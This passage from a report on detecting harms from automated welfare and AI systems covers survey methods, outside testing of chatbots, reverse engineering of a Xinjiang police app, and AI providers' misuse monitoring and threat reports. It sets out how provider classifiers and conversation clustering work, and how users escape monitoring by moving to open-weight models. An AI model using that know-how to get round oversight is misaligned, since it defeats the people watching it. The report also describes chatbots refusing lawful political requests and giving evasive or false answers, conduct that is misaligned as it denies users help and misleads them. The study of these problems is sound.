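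Randomised response, which grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner, keeps the interviewer from knowing what any one person's answer means. In one version, each person rolls a die out of the interviewer's sight. Anyone who rolls a one must say "yes", anyone who rolls a six must say "no", and everybody else tells the truth. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the person rolled a one.

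The researcher can still work out the overall share. One sixth of all answers are forced to be "yes" and two thirds are truthful, so:

true share = (observed share of "yes" − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 300 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 167 of them did so because of the die. The other 133 are among the roughly 667 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the truthful answers were "yes".

The method suits questions where an honest answer could get somebody into trouble. Interviewers could ask families whether an official had warned them not to appeal, or ask clerks whether they approve the program's fraud flags without reading the file. Using it to ask whether a payment stopped is pointless, because the office already knows.

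The protection is only partial. In the example, 20% of people have something to report, but 56% of those who say "yes" do. A vindictive official might consider that enough evidence against someone who said "yes", even though a court could not convict anyone on it.

The die also adds noise, so the survey needs more people. At a true share of 20%, it needs about three times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision. At 5% it needs almost eight times as many, or about 13,800 people instead of the 1,825 in the table above. The rule of 59 calls no longer works, because a single "yes" proves nothing. The method yields a rate, but researchers cannot use it to follow up individual cases or find witnesses.

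All of this assumes people follow the instructions. Somebody with nothing to hide may roll a one and still refuse to say "yes" for fear of looking guilty. If half the people in that position refused, the estimate in the example would fall from 20% to 10%. If fewer than a sixth of respondents say "yes", the formula gives a negative share, which is a strong sign that people are not following the instructions.

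Tests of whether people trust the method have had mixed results. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked voters in Mississippi how they had voted in an abortion referendum and compared the answers with the official count. Randomised response came much closer to the count than a direct question did. But in the experiments in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that it could give lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, because innocent people worried that a "yes" would look like a confession. Voters in Mississippi also had little to fear from the police, so researchers in a more repressive country would need to try the method first on a question whose true answer they know.

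### Who is missing from the sample

The people a phone survey cannot reach are often the ones the system has treated worst. In Telangana, the state had phone numbers for only 61% of the farmers. In the comparison areas, 10% of farmers with a listed number never cashed their cheques, compared with 28% of those without one. Even if every farmer with a listed number had answered accurately, a phone survey would have put the share who never cashed their cheques at 10%, when it was 17%. Officers who expected the calls did not neglect farmers without a listed number, but the calls alone could not have shown this.

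Phone surveys also miss people who do not answer. Of the Telangana farmers the call centre tried to reach, 48% completed the interview. If 5% of those who completed it had reported a problem, the share among everyone called could in theory be anywhere from 2% to 55%, depending on the people who did not answer or finish. The true figure would rarely be near either end. Researchers can narrow the range by visiting a random sample of the people they could not reach by phone.

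A sample drawn from the current list of recipients leaves out everyone the system has removed. Researchers need a copy of the list from before the cut-offs, or a list of the cancellations, as in Jharkhand. If a ministry overwrites its register every month, outsiders should try to get a copy early.

If a program wrongly denies people food or medical treatment, a survey may miss the worst cases because those people have died. Interviewers can ask families about everyone who lived in the household on the date of the decision, though this fails for people who lived alone.

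### Who may run such a survey

A government that does not want to know what a survey would find can refuse to help with it or permit it. The Telangana survey was possible because the state held the farmers' phone numbers and hired the call centre. The vaccine and malaria studies also had official permission. In Kenya, Odhiambo and colleagues needed approval from the national research commission and three ethics committees. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the health ministry and a university committee approved the survey.

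Data protection law may prevent even a willing ministry from giving independent groups its contact list. Some countries also restrict surveys themselves. China, for example, requires foreign organisations to get official approval for social surveys and to work through a licensed Chinese agency. If the authorities decide that a survey was illegal, local interviewers are at greater risk than the foreign organisation. An audit office with a legal right to the deployer's records is in a much better position, if it is independent enough to publish what it finds.

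Without a list, researchers can knock on doors in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and ask whether anyone in the home has lost a benefit. This method also reaches people without phones and people the ministry has deleted from its records, but it takes far more work. If 2% of households have lost the benefit, interviewers would have to visit about 2,950 homes to find 59 affected households.

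## Testing AI systems from outside

Researchers who cannot get a list of affected people, or who would endanger people by interviewing them, can sometimes test the system itself, using whatever parts of it they can reach without the deployer's cooperation. Anyone can question a public chatbot. Testing an online shop requires accounts, and testing an app requires a copy of it. Outsiders can test almost nothing about a fraud model that runs on a ministry's own servers.

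### The same question in several languages

Outsiders can test a chatbot or translation service by writing questions with known answers, asking each one in several languages and marking the replies. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models with 100 questions, mostly about health and population statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took the correct answers from official statistics. The table gives the average share of correct answers in two of the five languages.

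| Language of the question | About the UK | About the US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2% | 50.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 27.5% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

Language affected the scores, but the models did poorly on Nigerian facts mostly because they lacked the knowledge. When the researchers asked questions in Yorùbá and requested answers in English, the Nigerian score rose by only 1.9 points. Trouble writing Yorùbá was therefore not the main cause, though some models may still have misread the questions.

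A tester who only compared GPT-5.6's scores across languages would have missed most of these errors, because the scores were similarly low. The model answered 28% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and an average of 27% in the four Nigerian languages.

Scores also depend on the topic. In a separate English test on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn little from tables in PDF reports, and expect letting models look up the tables to help more than further training. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore do better than these scores suggest.

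The marking is a weak point because Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers, including its own, and the researchers left human checks of the marking for later. Also, 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, so a model that had learned the contents of that report would have scored far higher.

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) examined how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled questions about the 2024 European and American elections. The chatbots' safeguards worked significantly better in English than in languages such as German and Dutch.

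### Separating real differences from chance

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that a model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The choice of questions adds more random variation, because a different 100 questions would have produced a different score.

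Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate both. If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions right, the standard error of that share is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Claude Opus 5 got 28 of the 100 Nigerian questions right in English and 24 in Yorùbá. The standard errors are 4.5 and 4.3 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.3²), or 6.2. The 95% range for the 4-point gap is about −8 to +16, so there may be no gap at all. Mistral Large 3 got 17 right in English and 2 in Yorùbá. The 95% range for that gap is about 7 to 23 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

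This calculation does not account for the questions being the same in both languages. Miller recommends comparing the results question by question. Suppose Claude Opus 5 got 20 questions right in both languages, 8 only in English and 4 only in Yorùbá. Only the 12 questions it got right in just one language provide information about the gap, and the range narrows to between −3 and +11. With the same pattern of answers, a tester would need about 580 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4 points.

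Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one four times instead of once halves the variance. Repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Ten translations of one question also don't count as ten separate questions, since a model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too. In Miller's example, a test had 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was almost twice the one calculated by treating all 2,500 versions as unrelated.

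### Changing one detail of a request

Censorship is harder to test for than knowledge because a chatbot may refuse to answer for several reasons. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were responses stating that the model had no information about the politician it was asked about.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed only the place in otherwise identical requests. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in Chinese cities, cities of a foreign democracy and invented cities. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign country and 28.5% of those about invented places. Ignorance does not explain the high rate for China, because the models had no information about the invented cities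 and still refused those requests far less often. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so Chinese developers are not alone in treating China as a special case.

Conclusions about groups of models are much less certain than conclusions about a single change of wording. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were especially unlikely to help with political requests, compared with other harmful requests. The gap between the Chinese and American groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produced a difference at least that large.

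Counting refusals can also miss the answers that mislead people most. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the Chinese-language questions, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government had imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist, and a user who had never heard of him would have no reason to doubt it. Most of the models date from 2023, so current ones may behave differently.

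Evasive answers are another way to withhold help. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political questions were evasive in Chinese, compared with only 2% in English, so an English-language test that counted refusals would have missed most of the evasive answers.

Neither study can prove that Chinese regulation caused these patterns, because the models' training data may also have contributed. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English.

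### Test accounts and donated data

A platform that ranks products or sets prices may show each user something different, so a tester needs several accounts. The tester can create accounts that differ in only one respect, such as the user's apparent home district, and run the same search from each at the same moment. Prices can also vary at random, so the tester needs some pairs of identical accounts to measure that variation.

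Suppose a tester runs 20 matched pairs on a delivery app, and the account in the poorer district gets the higher price in 16 of them. If the district made no difference and the two prices were never equal, chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 0.6% of such tests.

Testers can also vary the dialect of their questions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a test of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which was more likely to give low-quality responses to questions in minoritised dialects of English. Typing questions into the real chatbot was slow, so the researchers also built an imitation, using another company's model and instructions they had found on the web that might have been Rufus's own. They could ask the imitation many more questions, but it had no access to Amazon's product information, so they could not check whether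 its answers were correct.

New test accounts have no friends or purchase history, and a platform may recognise them as fakes. Researchers can instead ask real users to donate data. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what the platform shows them, or they request a copy of their own data and pass it on. The reporter in Telangana used much the same method when persuading people to request their own welfare records.

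Donated data reflect real use, but volunteers differ in many ways. If users in one district pay more, the cause could be the district, their phones or what they bought last month. Volunteers are also likely to distrust the platform already. Test accounts are therefore better for finding what causes a difference, and donated data are better for checking whether real users experience it.

### Taking an app apart

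When officials or customers use a system through an app, outsiders who get a copy of the app can study its code. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) did this with an app that police and other officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the region's mass surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it.

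The code contained the forms that officials had to fill in and the reasons they could give for suspicion, so the researchers could recreate many of the app's screens. Officials recorded details down to a person's exact height and the colour of their car. The app labelled 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The system also flagged people for using more electricity than "normal" or leaving their registered area without permission. To check that the app was real, Human Rights Watch matched its digital certificate to that of another app from the same developer, and showed the screens to a person who knew the app, who recognised them.

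The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the system's servers, so they saw no actual cases. They could not tell from the code how many people the system flagged, how often it linked a record to the wrong person, or how often officials ignored a flag. The code also came from one version of the app, published in November 2017.

The missing error rate matters less here than it would for a benefits system, because the list of criteria was enough to show that the system targeted innocent people. Even someone whom the platform correctly recorded as using a lot of electricity had done nothing wrong. If a benefits app asks only reasonable questions, its errors probably lie in the data or the calculations on the server, which may not be visible in the app's code.

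### Measuring harm in the physical world

Some harms leave physical traces that outsiders can measure with their own instruments. The best-measured example is air pollution, and it did not involve AI. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a pollution monitor and began publishing hourly readings on Twitter. By 2020, 50 cities in 36 countries had embassy monitors.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *U.S. Embassy Air-Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, used satellite-based estimates of pollution in 466 cities to compare changes in the cities that received monitors with changes elsewhere. They estimate that the monitors reduced fine-particle concentrations by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. The World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5. Jha and La Nauze value the reduction in early deaths at $127 million for the median city in 2019.

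Any effect the monitors had on air quality must have come from what people did with the readings. Schoenberger, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, quotes a commentator, Burke, who presumes that greater awareness of the bad air led local officials to act. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the US government did not choose the cities at random, and some might have cleaned up their air anyway. In China, for instance, a former US environmental official credits the embassy with prompting the Chinese government to publish more data. But *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* (2016) describes public monitoring as expanding after the extreme smog of January 2013, which people would have noticed without a monitor.

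Host countries could not switch off the US embassies' air-quality monitors. Chinese officials demanded in 2012 that foreign embassies stop publishing readings, but the US embassy continued. The State Department itself stopped publishing them in March 2025, citing its budget. The journalist Root reports on the news site Devex that the monitors had been the only source of public air-quality data in 17 countries. CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* puts the number at 13 or more, counting only high-quality, government-sponsored monitors.

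The decision also affected research on earlier years. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, write that a journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper on five Indian cities because the raw data were no longer public. Anyone who depends on a foreign government's instrument should keep a public copy of its readings elsewhere.

Few AI failures can be measured from outside. Outsiders can look for automated censorship by checking which websites load in several countries, and they can count crashes involving self-driving cars. But no sensor can detect when an office wrongly stops a family's benefit.

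### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

A welfare fraud score, a police watch list and a bank's credit model usually have no public interface, and the people affected often do not know a model was involved. The systems most likely to do unseen harm are therefore also the hardest to test from outside. Published tests and incident databases will reveal much more about chatbots than about these systems. Unless someone leaks documents or an auditor gets access to the model, outsiders need a partner who can enter test cases into the system.

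A seeded test case is one the tester prepares so that they know the correct answer in advance. If a tool is public, outsiders can seed cases without help. An entry in the AI Incident Database, *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South*, reports, based on a single magazine article, that tools for detecting faked videos work less well on material from outside the West. Fact-checkers in Lagos or Dhaka could test the claim by filming genuine videos, making fake versions and running both through the tools.

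With a closed system, the partner might be an audit office with a legal right of access, a manager at the deployer, or a provider with a test copy. Even one well-chosen test case can expose a fault that has existed since launch and that outcome monitoring may miss. Robodebt's designers could have entered a fictional student who earned wages in only half the year and seen the false debt before the government sent any letters.

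Some seeded cases have to involve real people. A fictional family has no airline records, so it could not have been used to test Britain's child benefit checks. HMRC could have asked a few parents on its staff to fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, then checked whether the Home Office search listed them as having left the country.

Seeded cases can find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test. They also do not give an error rate for the population. If a program wrongly flags 6 of 40 invented families, its error rate for real families may not be 15%, because the tester probably chose difficult cases. A deployer that knows which cases are invented can make sure they pass, so the auditor should choose them and keep the list from the staff who handle them. On a live system, somebody must be able to cancel the invented cases before they lead to a payment or an investigation.

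### Legal risks to testers and their helpers

Outside testers often break a company's terms of use, for example by opening accounts under false names. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who did this to study discrimination would not violate the main US law against hacking. Companies can still block outside testers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected political advertisements through volunteers' browsers, citing users' privacy.

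Other countries may treat the same test as a crime. Laws against unauthorised computer access are often broad, and reverse-engineering an app can infringe copyright. A false application for a benefit or loan may count as fraud even if the tester never takes the money. A clerk who secretly enters invented cases for an outside group risks dismissal or prosecution, so an audit office with legal powers is a much safer partner. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered data "related to national security", which officials could interpret to include almost any finding about a police system.

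Testers abroad can avoid some of this danger, but their results may differ from what local users experience. Pan and Xu tested models through the APIs that companies offer to software developers. When they tried some of the models by hand, they found that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, sometimes closed a conversation and erased it, which their main test could not measure. They also mention that repeatedly asking blocked questions might get an account suspended. A helper inside China could test the public version, but would probably have to register with a phone number linked to an identity card and would then be sending dozens of forbidden questions under their own name.

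In Xinjiang, researchers could endanger people by contacting them for help. The app that Human Rights Watch examined marked encrypted messaging tools as suspicious and prompted officers to investigate relatives of people with foreign links, so a researcher's WhatsApp message asking how the system worked could have led it to flag the recipient. The organisation worked from a copy of the app and from interviews it had already done with former residents. It changed the interviewees' names and withheld their ethnicity, their place of origin and the interview locations.

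## What AI companies can see and must report

Many AI systems run on their developer's servers, unlike a fraud model on a ministry's own server, which outsiders cannot test. When somebody in Bamako or Tehran types a request to a chatbot, the text goes to the provider, which can keep and study it. The provider can therefore look for failures without a local reporter, a court order or a family willing to complain, and the local government usually cannot arrest its staff.

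*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, revealed a surveillance system in Mali. A Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, used the model to build a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice, flag those who use encryption, and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the subscriber designed the platform to obtain them without one. Malians could not have noticed the surveillance on their phones, and a local reporter who learned of it would have taken a great risk by publishing it.

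### From a conversation to a published case

The provider first has to keep the text. Its privacy rules and the customer's contract determine how long it keeps the text and whether its staff may look at it.

Software then sorts the conversations because there are far too many for people to read. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied whether talking to Claude can weaken people's control over their own decisions. Automated classifiers screened 1,499,397 interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025 and kept 110,233 (7.35%) for closer analysis, all without anyone reading the raw text.

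Rare misuse is much harder to pick out. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 helps build a surveillance system, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among 10 million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be real cases.

Grouping similar conversations helps staff see patterns that no single conversation reveals, such as many accounts making the same odd request. *Clio* (2024) introduced an early example, Anthropic's system of the same name. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, describes Clio's four stages. One language model notes what each conversation is about and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations.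 Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a last one grades the summaries for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. *Urania* (2025) points out that earlier tools lack a formal privacy guarantee, and proposes a method that has one because it releases only keywords that several conversations share.

Anthropic now calls its system Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outside researchers use it. In a pilot, teams at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR each wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic's staff checked every description and removed or edited about 2% to 3% of them. The researchers could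 publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

Such a tool could measure how often people in a given country tell a chatbot that their benefit has stopped. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", because Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question demands one. The minimum group size is a harder problem. If 0.5% of the 250,000 conversations came from one small country, that would be 1,250 conversations. With a minimum of 50, a complaint would have to appear in 4% of them to form its own group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more local problems. Drawing a larger sample from the country would help.

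The pilot also left out business customers and customers who connect their own software to Claude. A ministry or its supplier would most likely be one of these customers.

To investigate misuse, staff have to link conversations to an account, and the account to a person or an agency. Users often make this easier by revealing who they are. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location behind foreign phone numbers and private networks, but the people running them repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. Where the evidence is thinner, Anthropic says so. For example, it has only low confidence that a contractor, rather than state security itself, ran a Chinese operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

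The provider can then ban the account, warn other companies or the authorities, and publish the case. Few bans lead to a published case. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for breaking its rules of every kind, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The September 2026 report presents a small selection, which the company describes as its most notable and novel cases, so it cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

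### What the threat reports reveal about closed countries

The most useful cases for places with a weak independent press, courts and auditors are those in which the state was the user. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Both units built tools for the same case-management system, in which a person's file included their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab for "action".

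In China, a municipal police unit used Claude to write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police academy student used it to pick out ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

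A provider's records have two advantages over leaked files like those from Geedge Networks. No insider at the agency has to risk prison to supply them, and they include the user's instructions, which show what the user wanted as well as what the finished product can do.

Providers also find propaganda aimed at people in countries with weak media. One operator ran about 70 fake news sites, which carried 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to its government. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. In a Kenyan case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The tip led Anthropic to an account writing political posts in batches of 50. The posts praised a minister and criticised the opposition, but Anthropic found no sign that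 they had reached real people.

Readers mostly have to trust the company's account, because the conversations are private and the company picks the cases. Outsiders can check parts of it, because Anthropic publishes web addresses and account names that other investigators can look up. One of its findings also matches earlier journalism. In 2023 the reporters' network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the firm S2T, based on a brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. The platform that Anthropic caught at the pilot stage three years later had closely similar features.

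### How Boko Haram's use of chatbots became known

In July 2026 the public learned that the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram had been using commercial chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, uncovered this through 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members told her that both main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, their own security and reviews of past missions. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

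In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members she interviewed in summer 2025 and early 2026 said the group had started using AI years earlier. If they are right, several providers processed the group's AI conversations for years before a field researcher made the practice public.

According to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, OpenAI said that such use violates its policies and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards, while Google and Anthropic said that they design their models to reject dangerous requests. It is unclear from these replies whether any of the companies had already noticed the accounts. A provider might have banned some of them without saying so, to avoid warning the others.

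Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember in interviews, and 27 people are too few to show how widespread the practice was. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry that software wrote from press coverage, still presents it as fact that chatbots made the group's attacks more effective. That is hard to establish from recollections alone. The providers' logs could confirm dates, questions and answers, if the companies still have them and can find the accounts. The logs don't show who was typing or what they did next, so the interviews are still needed for that.

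The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since tested the safeguards from outside by asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks. It published the results in November 2026, as Juelich notes. Its investigators got workable plans from all four chatbots.

### What a provider's records leave out

Suppose a clerk pastes a widow's pension file into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it. The chatbot misreads a date and recommends refusal. The provider has the file and the answer but not the birth certificate that would reveal the mistake, and it never learns whether the clerk followed the advice or what happened to the widow. Anthropic's account of the Malian case also leaves the outcome unknown. It describes what the platform can do and cites other evidence that Malian security services have detained and abducted opponents,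 but it does not connect any detention to a dossier.

The clerk probably hasn't broken any of the provider's rules either. Threat reports cover misuse, so they leave out an office that uses a chatbot openly and gets bad answers. Insights-style research might show its errors, if someone looked for them and the provider included business customers.

A provider cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released the numbers that make it work, and run it without sending the questions or answers to a provider. The Malian intelligence service runs its platform on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not stop the surveillance. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement got in their way. Strict monitoring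 can therefore push the most determined users to models that providers cannot monitor. The Malian case also shows one way a provider can still learn about an offline system. The consultant used a hosted model to build it, so the provider could observe that work for a time.

Most of the systems that wrongly stopped people's benefits in Britain, Australia and Telangana would never have appeared in an AI laboratory's logs, because they matched records or applied rules on government computers. Their suppliers may hold some evidence of errors, but a company that earns most of its income from ministries has little reason to embarrass one. The governments in Anthropic's surveillance cases were not such customers. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, for example, so it lost no Iranian contracts by exposing the country's security agencies. It also linked an influence operation to officials of the United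 Arab Emirates, where an AI company might hope to sell, but that case involved covert use of an account, not software bought under a public contract.

### Who must report what

Companies chose to publish all these cases. The few laws that require reports mostly cover other kinds of harm, and the reports go to officials.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Does the public see it? | Does harm abroad count? |
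|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | EU AI Office | No duty to publish | Not ruled out |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish | No, reports go to the EU country where the incident occurred |
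| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Not ruled out, but few harms qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish reports | Not ruled out, but few harms qualify |
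| China's generative AI rules, since August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public report illegal content | The authorities | No duty to publish | No, the rules cover services in China |

Article 73 is the closest fit for a faulty benefits program, because high-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits. The duty was to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal of benefits could qualify. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They add that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system,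 and nobody is responsible for combining them.

A European company that sells the same program to a ministry in Africa would not have to report cases where the program fails families there. European authorities could learn of the fault only if it also caused a serious incident in the EU.

The two American state laws cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they don't require companies to report wrongly stopped pensions. They probably don't require companies to report Boko Haram's use of chatbots either, because California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not with conventional bombs. Companies might have to report a bombing that a chatbot helped with under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, because the EU definition of a serious incident includes events in which an AI system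 contributes indirectly to a death.

Whether companies in China have a duty to report AI incidents depends on the definition used. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes China because companies there must report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. Mengesha and colleagues do not list China. The Chinese duty may make things worse for people the state has wronged, because illegal content in China includes much political criticism. A company that follows the rule may be reporting what a dissident asked a chatbot to write.

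H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would cover more kinds of event than the state laws do. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, it would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and near-failures to misuse and catastrophes, begin with voluntary measures, and prepare for federal incident reporting. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expects that balancing political interests over the bill's terms and thresholds will be difficult. The outcome will largely determine whether the bill does anything for people abroad. Members will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

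### Why companies avoid writing harm down

Companies described fewer than 2% of their known incidents in filings to the American financial regulator. McGregor attributes this to the risk that a written record of harm will help people who sue. Plaintiffs who claim damages in American courts have to show they were harmed, and the courts can order a company to hand over its internal documents. The honest account of a failure that would most help a company make its product safer is therefore also the best evidence against it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor thinks courts may come to treat AI systems as potentially defective products too.

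Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments have long collected these and companies resist less.

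This would probably make products safer, even for people in countries where nobody can sue, since the same model is often used in many countries. It would do little to make failures public. A family in Nairobi would not learn why its application failed, and a legally protected whistleblower would have fewer documents to show. Lawsuits also help detect failures, as Michigan's jobless workers found, so records that lawyers have made harmless to the company are less useful to the public.

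Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Eight of the nine had systems beyond independent databases. Wei and Heim mainly argue that learning from failures and punishing them call for different designs, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Few systems therefore pursue both aims, and a government that wants both may need two systems. One could take voluntary reports from companies and their staff for learning, and the other could take public complaints that lead to audits.

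American aviation shows how voluntary reports can work. Pilots can describe safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons, and the regulator generally may not use the reports to punish them. The regulator also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach its reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added details to another 7%. Knowledge of an AI failure is just as scattered across different groups. But AI reporting would struggle to match 91%, because AI failures are easier to overlook than a bird in an engine.

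A legal duty to report addresses one part of McGregor's objection, that a company that volunteers its failures looks worse than a rival that says nothing, because the duty applies to both. Companies will still fear lawsuits unless legislators also limit how plaintiffs can use the reports, and that would take evidence away from victims.

Keeping reports confidential does more harm where other channels are weak. If an American carmaker reports a fatal crash in confidence, the local newspaper will probably cover the crash anyway. But when a provider confidentially reports that its software has stopped pensioners' payments in a country where journalists are afraid to publish, that report may be the only record outside the ministry. An agency could reduce the harm by withholding the company's name but publishing the country, the type of system and the number of people affected, though even that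 would identify the deployer in a small country with only one such system.

The information also has to reach the country concerned. Iradukunda recommends sharing incident reports across borders, through an international network of AI institutes and through agreements between governments. This suits the Boko Haram findings, because the Nigerian government is fighting the group, but not Mali, where a report to the government would reach the people who ordered the surveillance.

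## Keeping monitoring records honest

An office that monitors its own AI system keeps the records that would reveal the system's failures. It can alter the records, leave cases out, or hire an auditor who will not look closely. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control, where researchers can measure pollution independently and compare it with what officials or auditors reported.

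### When Chinese cities lost control of their readings

Until 2012 or 2013, local environmental bureaus in China collected air pollution readings and passed them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on air quality but did not validate the readings. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network that sent it their readings in real time and published them every hour.

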